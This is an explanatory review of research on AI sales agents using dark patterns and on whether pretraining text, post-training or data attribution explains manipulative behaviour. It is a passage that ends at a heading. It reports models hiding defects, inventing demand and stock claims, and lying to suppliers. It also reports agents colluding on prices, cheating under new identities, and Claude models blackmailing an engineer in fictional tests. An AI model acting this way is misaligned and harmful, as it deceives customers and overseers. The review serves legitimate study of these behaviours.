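Researchers have recorded AI sellers inventing discounts, setting artificial deadlines and making false claims about demand, but nobody appears to have published how often agents do this unprompted. The studies with proper counts mostly cover lies about other facts. They suggest that how much a model manipulates depends heavily on the task, which is a problem for any single-cause explanation.

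### A seller that knows the facts

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) gave language models the role of a seller and a file listing the product's true features, its marketing claims and its known defects. A scripted buyer asked five factual questions, such as whether a used car had been in an accident. A program compared each answer with the file and marked it accurate, misleading or false.

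Selling was one of six tasks, which together made up 13,590 runs. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V4 Pro, although the paper's list of technical identifiers gives GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 for two of them. In every task, the researchers varied three things:

- Instructions had five levels, from forbidding manipulation, through no instruction at all, to permitting it.
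- Reward had three levels. In the bargaining task it was a fine for lying, which at the top level made lying a losing move. In the sales task it was only a sentence in the prompt, promising up to 100 points per sale.
- Difficulty also had three levels, and set how much manipulation would help. In the sales task, it rose from products with no defects to products with several severe ones.

The table shows how strongly the measured behaviour changed with each factor, averaged over the six models and ignoring direction. Each task has its own measure, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

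| Task | How the model could manipulate | Instructions | Reward | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Overstate how much it values its share of a resource | 0.112 | 0.250 | 0.034 |
| Village | Promise to pay into a common pool, then pay less | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.023 |
| Inbox triage | Bury emails on a topic the company dislikes | 0.104 | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| Sales | Hide or deny a product's defects | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0.087 |
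| Debate | Persuade jurors of a false claim | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.056 |
| Committee | Overrate a candidate it has a secret link to | 0.327 | 0.181 | 0.603 |

In the sales task, the quality of the product mattered more than three times as much as the instructions. Part of that effect is built into the task, because a seller with a flawless product has no defects to hide. When the prompt forbade manipulation, all six models gave misleading or false answers less than 5% of the time. When the prompt allowed manipulation, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate reached 19%.

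The promise of points per sale made almost no difference, whereas in the shoe-shop study dark patterns became more common after requests for more customers. Those requests gave the model a new reason to sell. A model in the role of a seller already has that reason, so a bonus mostly repeats it.

The sales task doesn't measure shop tactics, since the buyer never asks about stock, deadlines or popularity. The published sample conversation suggests that these tactics can appear anyway. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had permission to manipulate and the highest reward, gave a car's mileage as 90,000 km when the file listed 150,000. It also called the car "highly sought-after" and said the buyer wouldn't have to "wait for inventory", but the program had no category for such remarks.

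The program may also be too lenient on the answers it does score. In the same conversation, the file listed the timing belt as due for replacement. The model mentioned belts only as parts that wear out with age, and the program marked the answer accurate. However, Zaman and Nordby's team checked 30 answers by hand and agreed with the program on all of them.

### No stable ranking of models

Zaman and colleagues also ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five tasks and compared the rankings. A Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. The correlation averaged 0.055 across the ten pairs of tasks and was negative for four of them, including sales and debate (−0.54). Zaman and colleagues conclude that models have no stable tendency to manipulate that carries over from one task to another.

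The evidence for this is weaker than the number of runs suggests, because each correlation compares only six models. With six models, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the tests could easily miss a moderate shared tendency. The rankings also come from runs in which the prompt permitted manipulation, so they reflect capability more than propensity. The debate task measured whether jurors changed their minds, which depends on skill as much as on willingness.

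Some behaviors did carry over between tasks. Llama 3.3 70B manipulated in both the village and inbox tasks despite an explicit prohibition. Claude Opus 4.7 generally reacted less than the other models to changes in instructions and reward, and in the inbox task it almost never buried an email, even when allowed to.

The tasks fall into two groups. In sales, debate and committee work, the model misrepresents facts, and difficulty had the largest effect. In bargaining, the village and the inbox, Zaman and colleagues class the manipulation as about the model's actions or commitments, and instructions or rewards had the largest effect. They predicted the inbox result before running that task, which makes the division more credible. But across all six tasks, the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant once they accounted for results from the same task not being independent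 (p = 0.106).

If the division holds up, different shop tactics may need different explanations. "Only 3 left" is a claim about a fact, while "the price goes up at midnight" is a commitment by the seller. A model might then invent stock levels mainly when the true figure would hurt the sale, and invent deadlines mainly when its instructions don't rule them out, though nobody appears to have tested this.

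### What this implies for a single cause

The results from these six models are modest evidence against the combined idea that marketing text in pretraining gave each model a general readiness to manipulate and that some models were trained on much more of it than others. If both were true, the models trained on more of this text should rank high on every task.

These results don't count against a weaker version of the hypothesis. All six models were trained on much the same web text, so marketing text might have made every one of them somewhat more manipulative, and a ranking can't reveal an influence they all share.

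The difference between tasks also fits the idea that models learn sales tactics as part of a genre, and so use them when selling but not when sorting email. An explanation based on pretraining therefore has to be specific about context. It also has to allow for other causes, since product defects, instructions and fines changed the models' behaviour while their pretraining stayed the same.

### Invented discounts and deadlines

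Tests of sales skill are closer to shop tactics, but they reward sales rather than honesty. In *Sell More, Play Less*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 models sell financial products and consumer goods in 1,805 scenarios in Chinese and English. In each test, the simulated customer was either GPT-4o or CustomerLM, a model the researchers had trained on more than 8,000 sales conversations.

The sellers were explicitly told to follow a script but occasionally offered discounts that weren't in it. In one conversation, Doubao-1.5-pro, a Chinese model, approached a customer again after a first rejection. When the customer asked for time, the model responded with a limited-time discount, social proof and a scarcity claim. The customer, who had been politely putting off the decision, then refused outright. This is the clearest published example of all three tactics together in a conversation.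 Su and colleagues don't report how common either behaviour was.

Sellers in *EvoEmo* (2025) threatened to raise the price unless the buyer committed within five rounds, and reserved a good price for "immediate decision-makers". They also made false claims about demand. But the researchers had optimised these agents to get better prices, so the tactics may come from that optimisation. The price threat isn't necessarily deceptive, because the seller controls the price and could follow through.

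Some designers instruct their sales agents to use urgency. Researchers gave the seller agent in *What Makes a Sale?* (2026) four strategies based on seven sales scripts from a retail company. One was to give the customer a concrete reason to buy now, such as the season. An agent that mentions a deadline under such instructions is doing what its designers asked. A real company's sales agent may well have similar instructions, in which case we could learn little about pretraining from its behaviour.

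Simulated customers are another weakness of these tests. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares them with real customers at 595 points in sales conversations. After the seller pushed to close the deal, real customers resisted 18.9% of the time and simulated ones 10.7%. Tests with simulated customers can therefore make pressure look more effective than it is. The effect on how often sellers use pressure is harder to predict, because a seller has less reason to press a customer who gives in early.

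### Agents that run a shop

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models in business settings, created Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. In the Arena version, usually four models compete at the same location. Each starts with $500, buys stock, sets prices and can email the others. Their instructions are to make a profit and include no rules about honesty.

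*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 of these emails from 13 models and classified 12.6% as misaligned, meaning they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to fix prices. A language model read each email, and a program checked factual claims against the simulation's records. Two judge models from other developers gave similar rates (11.5% and 10.4%).

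Artificial urgency counts as manipulation in this scheme but has no separate figure, so only an upper limit can be estimated. About 65% of the 325 misaligned emails made false claims and about 21% involved collusion, which leaves roughly 46 for manipulation and threats together, or less than 2% of all the emails. Artificial urgency can only be part of that. Invented stock levels must also have been rare among the claims the program could check. Of about 245 false claims, 207 were about past payments or deliveries, so at most about 38 could have been about stock.

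These limits are rough, because in a check of 50 emails the judge missed three of the seven that a researcher had marked as misaligned. They also don't apply to shoppers, because the emails went to competitors, who could see the stock in each other's machines and would have been hard to fool with a false count.

It isn't clear how much of the dishonesty was deliberate. Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School, who studied the same simulations, told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that misconduct such as withholding refunds and colluding on prices "was not an accident". Li and colleagues had summaries of the model's reasoning for 218 of the misaligned emails. The summaries confirmed intent in 33 cases, mostly collusion, but in none of the 131 false factual claims. The models rarely checked their facts before writing, so many of the false claims could be due to poor bookkeeping.

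The differences between models are more relevant to pretraining. The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1%, and most of that variation was between models from the same developer. The typical spread was 10.0 percentage points within a developer's models and 2.2 points between the developers' averages. With three to five models per developer, chance alone would produce a spread of about 5 points between the averages, so there is no sign that developers differ. Models from one developer probably share much of their pretraining data, so the corpus is unlikely to explain most of the variation. Part of the variation is noise, because some models sent as few as 21 emails.

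A model also had 1.65 times the odds of sending a misaligned email if the recipient had recently sent it one. Low stock raised the odds by a factor of 1.58, although that result weakened when other judges labelled the emails.

Behaviour can also change between model versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports some price cartels but none of the deception the company had found in earlier Claude models. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, deception returned with Claude Fable 5, which falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that Claude Opus 5 also lied to suppliers about better offers and broke 11 agreements with competitors.

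An invented rival offer, like a fake low-stock warning, is a claim about the market that the other side can't easily check, and it makes waiting look risky. But bluffing about other offers is at least as typical of haggling as of shop pages, and a model could have learned it from novels or negotiation guides.

Sellers can also exploit reputation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), seller agents worked in a simulated market where buyers could judge them only by reputation. When researchers probed the sellers' plans, every seller intended to cheat near the end, when a bad reputation could no longer hurt it. In 63.4% of cases, sellers planned to shed a bad reputation by returning under a new identity. These plans show agents treating buyers' trust as something to manage for profit, though they are plans rather than actions and don't involve invented reviews.

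### Agents as buyers

People also use agents to shop for them, and two studies tested whether dark patterns work on these agents. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each and gave six agents an ordinary task on each site, such as buying a product. All six avoided the patterns that used urgency, scarcity and social proof. They did much worse when the site had already made a choice for them. On a site with a pre-ticked box, four agents left it ticked and the other two stopped to ask the user.

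Agents could avoid a tactic without recognising it. No agent recognised more than six of the 16 patterns in its written reasoning. On a site that used emotional language, GPT-4o explained its choice as "Selecting the first item with a reasonable price". An agent that considers only the price will also ignore a countdown. When agents noticed a problem, they often didn't fix it if doing so took an extra step.

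*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) ran a larger test on 55 real websites, including Amazon and Starbucks. A browser extension inserted dark patterns into the pages while five agents and 29 people carried out tasks from a set of 313. Most of the people believed the patterns were part of the sites. The table shows how often each group avoided the dark patterns.

| Pattern | People | Agents, lowest to highest |
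|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy (the unwanted option is more prominent) | 100% | 95–100% |
| Fake social proof | 91% | 93–94% |
| Forced action | 92% | 83–92% |
| Confirmshaming | 85% | 83–97% |
| Pop-up advert | 86% | 66–100% |
| Disguised advert | 60% | 45–84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 34–52% |
| Preselected option | 44% | 13–37% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–15% |

Overall, people avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. The test had no category for urgency or scarcity. Its example of fake social proof put a false claim of popularity next to a button for a free trial, and an agent passed by choosing "No, thanks". This was fairly easy to resist, because an agent with a specific errand has little reason to accept a trial. A harder test would be choosing between two similar kettles, one with a false claim that thousands of people had bought it.

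We can't infer whether an agent would use a tactic from whether it falls for one. An agent's failures can also depend on how it reads the page. In SusBench, agents that saw only a screenshot avoided 84% of disguised adverts. Agents that also received the page's code avoided 45% to 69%, perhaps because their software marked the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it. Guo and colleagues found the reverse with pop-ups, where the code helped agents find a faint close button.

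GPT-4o avoided urgency, scarcity and social proof when it acted as a shopper in the test by Tang and colleagues, but when it designed the shoe shop, it added all three to help its client sell more.

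## Can a model's behaviour be traced to its pretraining text?

A model's behaviour can be traced to its pretraining text only in part, and nobody appears to have done this for dark patterns. Researchers look for causes in two main ways. In controlled pretraining, they train models that differ only in their data and compare how the models behave. With data attribution, they estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular output of a finished model. Controlled pretraining gives much stronger evidence. Such experiments have shown that fairly small amounts of text can change which brand a model favours and how it predicts an AI will behave, although post-training can shrink or even reverse these effects.

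### How influence functions work

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution would be to delete it, retrain the model and see what changes. Nobody can do that for billions of documents, so researchers estimate the change from the finished model. The best-known method uses influence functions:

$$I(z, q) = \nabla L(q)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

*z* is a training document and *q* is the output to explain. *L* is the model's loss on a text, which is high when the model gives that text a low probability. The gradient ∇*L* shows how the loss would change with a small change in each of the model's internal numbers. If a shop page and an output have similar gradients, a change that makes one more probable also makes the other more probable, so training on the page probably encouraged the output. The matrix *H* describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.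 Its inverse gives more weight to directions in which the numbers can move with little effect on what else the model has learned.

For a language model, *H* is far too large to invert, so every practical method approximates it. The formula also assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of large models.

Another weakness, more important for marketing, is that the formula estimates the effect of deleting one document and can miss the combined effect of many similar ones. If "Only 3 left in stock" appears on 10,000 shops' pages, deleting one page changes almost nothing, even if the pages together taught the model the phrase.

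### What attribution finds

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. When a model played a role, the most influential training texts were mainly examples or descriptions of similar behaviour, which suggests imitation rather than planning. The influence was spread across many texts rather than concentrated in a few. If this also holds for selling, a model that writes a fake deadline is drawing on many texts, which may include descriptions of pushy sellers as well as shop pages.

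In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) used retraining to check whether such estimates are right. They trained small models with and without the sentences that had a certain property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact. Then they tested whether influence functions pointed to the sentences they had removed.

Success depended heavily on the property. For constructions like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the construction. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% mentioned both the city and the country. In a test of words like "himself", influence functions reached 30%, while a keyword search reached 100%. Many of the remaining sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, a sentence that mentions Paris but not France may help a model connect the two.

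A model trained on Wikipedia learned about 660 of the facts that its corpus supported. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a second model without the supporting sentences, and it still got about 60% of those facts right. It may have relied on indirect evidence or on supporting sentences that the filter missed. Similarly, a model trained on a corpus without low-stock warnings might still be able to write them.

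Influence functions applied to the output "Only 3 left in stock" would probably return other pages with those words. Those pages would help explain how the model can produce the phrase, but not why it made the claim. A better query would start from a prompt stating that the warehouse holds 400 pairs. The researcher would compare a continuation giving the false count with one giving the true count, and rank documents by how much they raise the probability of the false one relative to the true one. Sindlinger and colleagues used this kind of contrast, and for two of their four constructions they could not find the right sentences without it. Nobody appears to have tried it on shop text.

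Tracing a trait instead of a single output is another way to avoid matching on words. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait, such as "evil", and estimated how each training example affects it. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmless and harmful examples. When they removed the examples with the highest estimated effects and retrained, the trait became much weaker. Researchers might likewise use a direction for deceptive selling to find documents that share a tactic but no phrases.

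However, those were small fine-tuning datasets. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds with standard influence functions and 57 seconds with the fastest shortcut that Kowal and colleagues tried. At those speeds, scoring a billion documents on the same hardware would take about 37 years with standard influence functions and 22 months with the shortcut.

Other evaluations are less encouraging. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings it tested. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that influence scores can identify fine-tuning data that makes a model behave worse or better, but it found no convincing reason why those examples mattered, and the top examples differed between models. Results can also depend on the attribution method, and *On Representational and Functional Alignment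 of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on a single one may give an incomplete view of what influenced a model.

Tracing behaviour to pretraining data is also difficult when the corpus is unavailable. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) searched an open substitute for the models' secret corpora, looking for web documents that strongly activate internal features linked to bad behaviour. The paper notes that strong activation doesn't show that a document helped create the feature, and that the direct test, adding or filtering such documents during training, was beyond the project's budget. A sales page could activate a "manipulation" feature because it contains manipulation, even if the model learned the feature from spy novels. The same caution applies to *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), which measures how strongly the dataset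 from each training stage activates a direction for sycophancy.

### Teaching a model to prefer a brand

Graf and colleagues ran the closest controlled experiment with commercial text. For each of three pairs of brands, such as Citroën and Renault, they wrote 60 short questions with answers that favour the first brand. One answer recommends Citroën for rough roads because its cars are more stable and comfortable. They mixed 40 of the 60 into ordinary web text and pretrained models of five sizes on it, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The biased text made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens.

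Graf and colleagues tested the models on the other 20 questions by comparing the probability of an answer favouring the promoted brand with that of the same answer with the brand names swapped. A model with no preference would favour the promoted brand about 50% of the time. They then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning on ordinary chat and safety examples, with none of the biased text, and repeated the test. The table gives the results for the largest model.

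| Biased share of pretraining tokens | Prefers the promoted brand, base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

The models differed only in the added text, so the result is good evidence that this text caused the preference in the base models. When the added text made up one token in 100,000, it produced more than half of the largest effect, and above one in 10,000 the effect barely grew. The rough estimate of 0.05% for urgency, scarcity and social proof in a cleaned corpus is within the range that Graf and colleagues tested.

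Most of the preference then disappeared during fine-tuning. The largest model kept about 14% of it at the highest dose, compared with about 40% for the smallest. The remaining gap at 1.3 billion parameters is under three points, which is too small to be sure of with 20 test questions per pair of brands.

The format of the text also mattered. The results in the table come from text formatted as a conversation, with user and assistant labels. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, the 1.3-billion-parameter base model learned the preference almost as well (a rise of 18.2 points), but the effect disappeared after fine-tuning (−0.3 points). The unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer. A product page looks even less like a conversation with an assistant, so its influence might fade at least as much.

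Real marketing is also less repetitive than the text in this experiment. The 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so 0.1% of that is 52 million tokens, made from only 40 short texts. Each must have appeared more than 20,000 times. Deduplication would remove most of that repetition from a real corpus, which would also contain rival brands' praise of themselves.

The biggest limitation for this topic is that the models learned a claim and not a tactic. The training text stated that Citroën is better than Renault, and the test measured whether the model favoured Citroën. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would promote a brand it had never encountered, or invent a deadline to sell its products. To test for a learned tactic, researchers would train a model on pages that use false scarcity to sell shoes and kettles, then ask it to write a page for a product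 absent from the training text, so that it couldn't rely on copying a claim.

### Documents about how AIs behave

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a more general tendency. They asked whether text about AI systems makes a model more likely to choose "misaligned" actions, which go against what its developers and users want, such as deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

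The researchers pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then midtrained them on another 50 billion tokens. Midtraining is a shorter stage that continues pretraining on selected text. They trained one model on ordinary data. For another, they removed text about AI, which meant dropping 9.3% of the pretraining documents. For other models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs face difficult choices and behave either badly or well.

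The test had 4,174 scenarios, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action. Tice and colleagues had based the synthetic documents on 2,671 of these, which came from articles and similar sources. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect extends to scenarios the documents didn't cover. After pretraining, all models had the same post-training. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action when the prompt called it an AI or an AI assistant.

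| Training text | Base, article scenarios | Base, textbook scenarios | Post-trained, article scenarios | Post-trained, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Badly behaved AIs added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Badly behaved AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 60% | 47% | 41% |
| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

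These results are the best evidence that pretraining text can shape behaviour as well as beliefs. On the article scenarios, removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points before post-training and by 10 points afterwards. The gap after post-training was only 4 points when the prompt didn't say that the model was an AI assistant, so its size depends partly on the prompt's wording.

In the third row, adding documents about badly behaved AIs throughout training made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training this model was clearly better than the one trained on ordinary data. Adding the same kind of document only in midtraining made the model worse both before and after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Extra dark-pattern text could conceivably do the same, by giving the model a clearer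 idea of what manipulation is. An experiment that tests only base models, or adds the text only at the end, could therefore give the wrong answer about finished assistants.

The study has several weaknesses. It tested models on choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well in a long task, and each model comes from a single training run. The synthetic documents also closely resembled the article scenarios, although the drop from 40% to 6% on textbook scenarios shows that the models learned more from the good examples than the answers to particular questions.

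OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested documents from the same collection on a larger reasoning model similar to o4-mini. Two versions were midtrained on about 340 million tokens of either good or bad examples, and a third had neither. The models then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks, without safety training. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic chat tests, the versions trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same as each other, and at or above the third. All three scored about the same when averaged over the tests in which models acted as agents. The OpenAI researchers suspect that both kinds of document helped mainly by making the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

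Anthropic had more success in *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes chose to blackmail an engineer in fictional tests. They concluded that safety training hadn't covered such situations, so the models followed patterns learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's guiding principles and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate runs, the gains from such documents persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

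The two companies used different documents, models and later training, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The drop to 19% is weak evidence about what originally caused the blackmail. Stories about admirable AIs could reduce blackmail whether the behaviour came from science fiction, from post-training or from the model's own reasoning about its goal. Likewise, if training on honest product pages made a model sell more honestly, that wouldn't prove it had learned dishonesty from shops' marketing text. Training a model without the suspected text is a better test of cause.

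In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small change to fine-tuning data can largely remove even a strong effect of earlier training text. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about an invented charter for assigning crews to trading ships, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and choosing the cheapest crew led to the same answer. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew, that figure fell to 13%. The model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking a model about its values is a poor way to detect such a change.

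In the same study, two of the charter's rules never came up in fine-tuning. The model followed them 53% of the time if it had trained on the charter documents, and 19% if it had not. The advantage shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced documents that showed an AI applying these rules with documents that only described how AIs follow them. Shop pages demonstrate dark patterns, while most critical articles describe them, so there is some reason to expect shop pages to influence behaviour more, even if marketing guides and criticism teach the model more about why the tactics work.

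Unlike marketing text, however, these documents are about AIs, and the tests measure how an AI behaves. A shop page with a fake countdown doesn't describe an AI, so the model would have to generalise from how sellers behave to how AI assistants behave.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would need several corpora that are identical except in how they treat dark-pattern text. At least four are useful:

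| Corpus | Treatment of dark-pattern text | What it would help to show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Left as it is | The baseline |
| Removed | Replaced by ordinary shop text of the same length | Whether the text has any effect |
| Rewritten | Same products and facts, without the pressure or false claims | Whether the tactics matter, or just the products and facts on those pages |
| Criticised | Replaced by articles that explain and criticise the tactics | Whether describing a tactic has the same effect as using it |

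If researchers deleted the pages, the model would also learn less about kettles and shoes, and it might write worse shop pages for that reason alone. Rewriting the pages would cause a different problem, because the language model used to rewrite them would leave traces of its own style. To control for that, researchers could have the same language model paraphrase the pages in the "kept" corpus, with instructions to preserve every deadline and stock warning.

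The researchers would need a classifier to find the dark-pattern text. False positives make it hard to count dark patterns in a corpus, but they do less harm in this experiment, since treating some innocent pages as dark patterns changes little. Missed pages do more harm, because they leave the tactics in the corpora that are supposed to lack them. The researchers should therefore set the classifier to catch as many of these pages as possible and accept more false positives.

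The natural amount of dark-pattern text may be too small to have a measurable effect, so a fifth corpus could include more of it, about 1%, which was the share of synthetic documents in the study by Tice and colleagues. An effect at that level would show only that dark-pattern text can change behaviour when it is much more common than usual, while finding no effect would make the natural amount an unlikely cause of manipulation.

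All the models would then get the same post-training, and the researchers would test each one before and after. Before post-training, the models would continue half-written pages. If a page says 400 pairs are in stock, the researchers could measure the probability the model assigns to "Only 3 left". After post-training, the models would design shop pages, advise shoppers and act as sellers. Every prompt would include the true facts, so that software could check most of the models' claims.

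Some tests should include open requests for dark patterns. If the "removed" models can still write them on request but use them less often unasked, the text affected propensity more than capability. Other tests should cover tactics that stayed the same in every corpus, such as making people feel guilty for ending a conversation. A change in the use of these tactics would suggest that marketing text had taught a broader readiness to manipulate, which is a much stronger claim than that models copy shops' style.

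### How many answers, and how many models?

Suppose that a model trained on the "kept" corpus makes a false claim on 37% of its pages, and one trained on the "removed" corpus does so on 30%. The number of pages needed from each model to detect this difference is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.37 \times 0.63 + 0.30 \times 0.70)}{(0.37 - 0.30)^2} \approx 710$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. A study with 100 pages per model would usually miss such a difference.

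The formula assumes that the pages are independent, as they roughly would be with 710 different prompts. Ten pages from each of 71 prompts contain less information, because some prompts lead to false claims much more often than others. If pages from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, the required number of pages rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, to about 2,600 from 260 prompts.

But even a million pages from two models would show only that those two models differ. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order of the data, so two models trained on the same corpus can behave differently. To attribute the difference to the corpus, researchers need to train several models on each one. If results from runs on the same corpus have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, researchers would need about five runs per corpus, with 710 pages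 from each run, for a roughly 80% chance of detecting the fall from 37% to 30%.

Few studies repeat even the stages of training that take less compute. Anthropic averaged over four runs in an experiment with documents about a model's guidelines. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) swapped the fine-tuning datasets of two pretrained models and fine-tuned each combination three times. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded, models that shared their pretraining resembled each other more than models that shared their fine-tuning data. Reusing existing base models takes far less compute than pretraining new ones. It can suggest that a behaviour comes from pretraining, but not which text is responsible, because the two base models differed in much more than one kind of document. Identifying the text would require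 pretraining the same model on different corpora, which Itzhak and colleagues considered and called "costly and unrealistic".

The compute needed depends on the size of the models. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, so four corpora with five runs each would need 400,000. The largest model in the brand experiment trained in about nine hours on four machines. If each machine had the usual eight GPUs, that is about 288 GPU-hours per run, or about 5,800 for all 20 runs. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used about as much, 5,700 GPU-hours, just to check attribution results by retraining.

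A university group could afford the experiment with small models, but a model with 1.3 billion parameters may be too weak to design a convincing shop or hold a sales conversation. Adding the dark-pattern text only in midtraining would make larger models affordable, because every version could start from the same pretrained model. This is risky because, in the study by Tice and colleagues, the timing of the bad examples determined whether the finished model was better or worse than the baseline. A sensible compromise would be to train all 20 small models first, then train one large model on the "kept" corpus and one on the "removed" corpus to see whether any difference goes in the same direction as in the small models.

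## How much of the behaviour comes from training after pretraining?

Post-training can make a model much more manipulative with no change to its pretraining. In the clearest cases, experiments reward models for winning approval or changing someone's mind, and the models learn to lie or make up evidence. Nobody appears to have measured how much of an ordinary assistant's manipulation comes from post-training. It may also strengthen habits the model picked up in pretraining, in which case both stages would be causes.

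### Fine-tuning on honest arguments

The Attempt to Persuade Evaluation measures whether a model tries to persuade someone, regardless of whether it succeeds. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) generated 600 claims for it, 100 in each of six categories, from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and calls for violence. The tested model is told to persuade a user of one claim. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts by doubting the claim, and also judges whether each reply is an attempt to persuade. On a sample of replies, the judge agreed with the majority of three human raters 84% of the time.

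In this test, GPT-4o argued for 59 of the 100 plainly harmful claims but refused every request for direct help with the same acts. *Emergent Persuasion* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2025) removed the instruction to persuade, so the model made every attempt without being told to.

Chang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that had already been through post-training, before and after fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments. The arguments came from a dataset of 1,294 that Anthropic had collected on 56 fairly uncontroversial claims. They excluded the 280 that were deliberately deceptive. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on stereotypically "evil" replies. The table shows how often each version argued for claims in the three most worrying categories.

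| Claims | Before | After honest arguments | After "evil" replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Weakening human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

The honest arguments also raised the rate on harmless opinions from 59% to 72%, but made almost no difference on controversial topics. The jump on conspiracy theories is far too large to be chance. The 4% is much less certain. If the model answered once per claim, the difference between 0 and 4 in 100 has a p-value of about 0.12.

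It isn't clear that the model became pushier in general. In every training example, the user's message was a claim and the reply argued for it, so the model may have learned to defend whatever claim is under discussion. A control model fine-tuned on balanced answers about the same claims would have helped rule this out. The evaluation also doesn't count attempts to argue against a claim, so it misses cases where the model tried to talk someone out of a conspiracy theory.

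Chang and colleagues also tried steering, which means adding a direction to a model's internal activity while it writes. They used directions for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and a "persuasion" direction that they built from 36 pairs of replies in the original evaluation. None of these consistently increased attempts to persuade. This is weak evidence against the idea that fine-tuning just activates a persuasive character already present in the model, although the directions may have been poorly chosen.

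Truthful text made the model argue for false claims. If pretraining text works the same way, not only pages with fake deadlines but also honest sales copy could make a model pushier.

However, the 1,014 arguments were a much smaller body of text than the dark-pattern text in pretraining data, and a more concentrated one. At a few hundred tokens each, they total less than half a million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the estimated dark-pattern text in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens. They were the only text in the model's last stage of training, whereas dark-pattern text is mixed with far more text of other kinds and comes before all of post-training. Ordinary fine-tuning removed most of a pretrained preference for a brand, so an effect of text at the end of training is weak evidence that the same text would have a lasting effect at the start.

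### Does this training make models more convincing?

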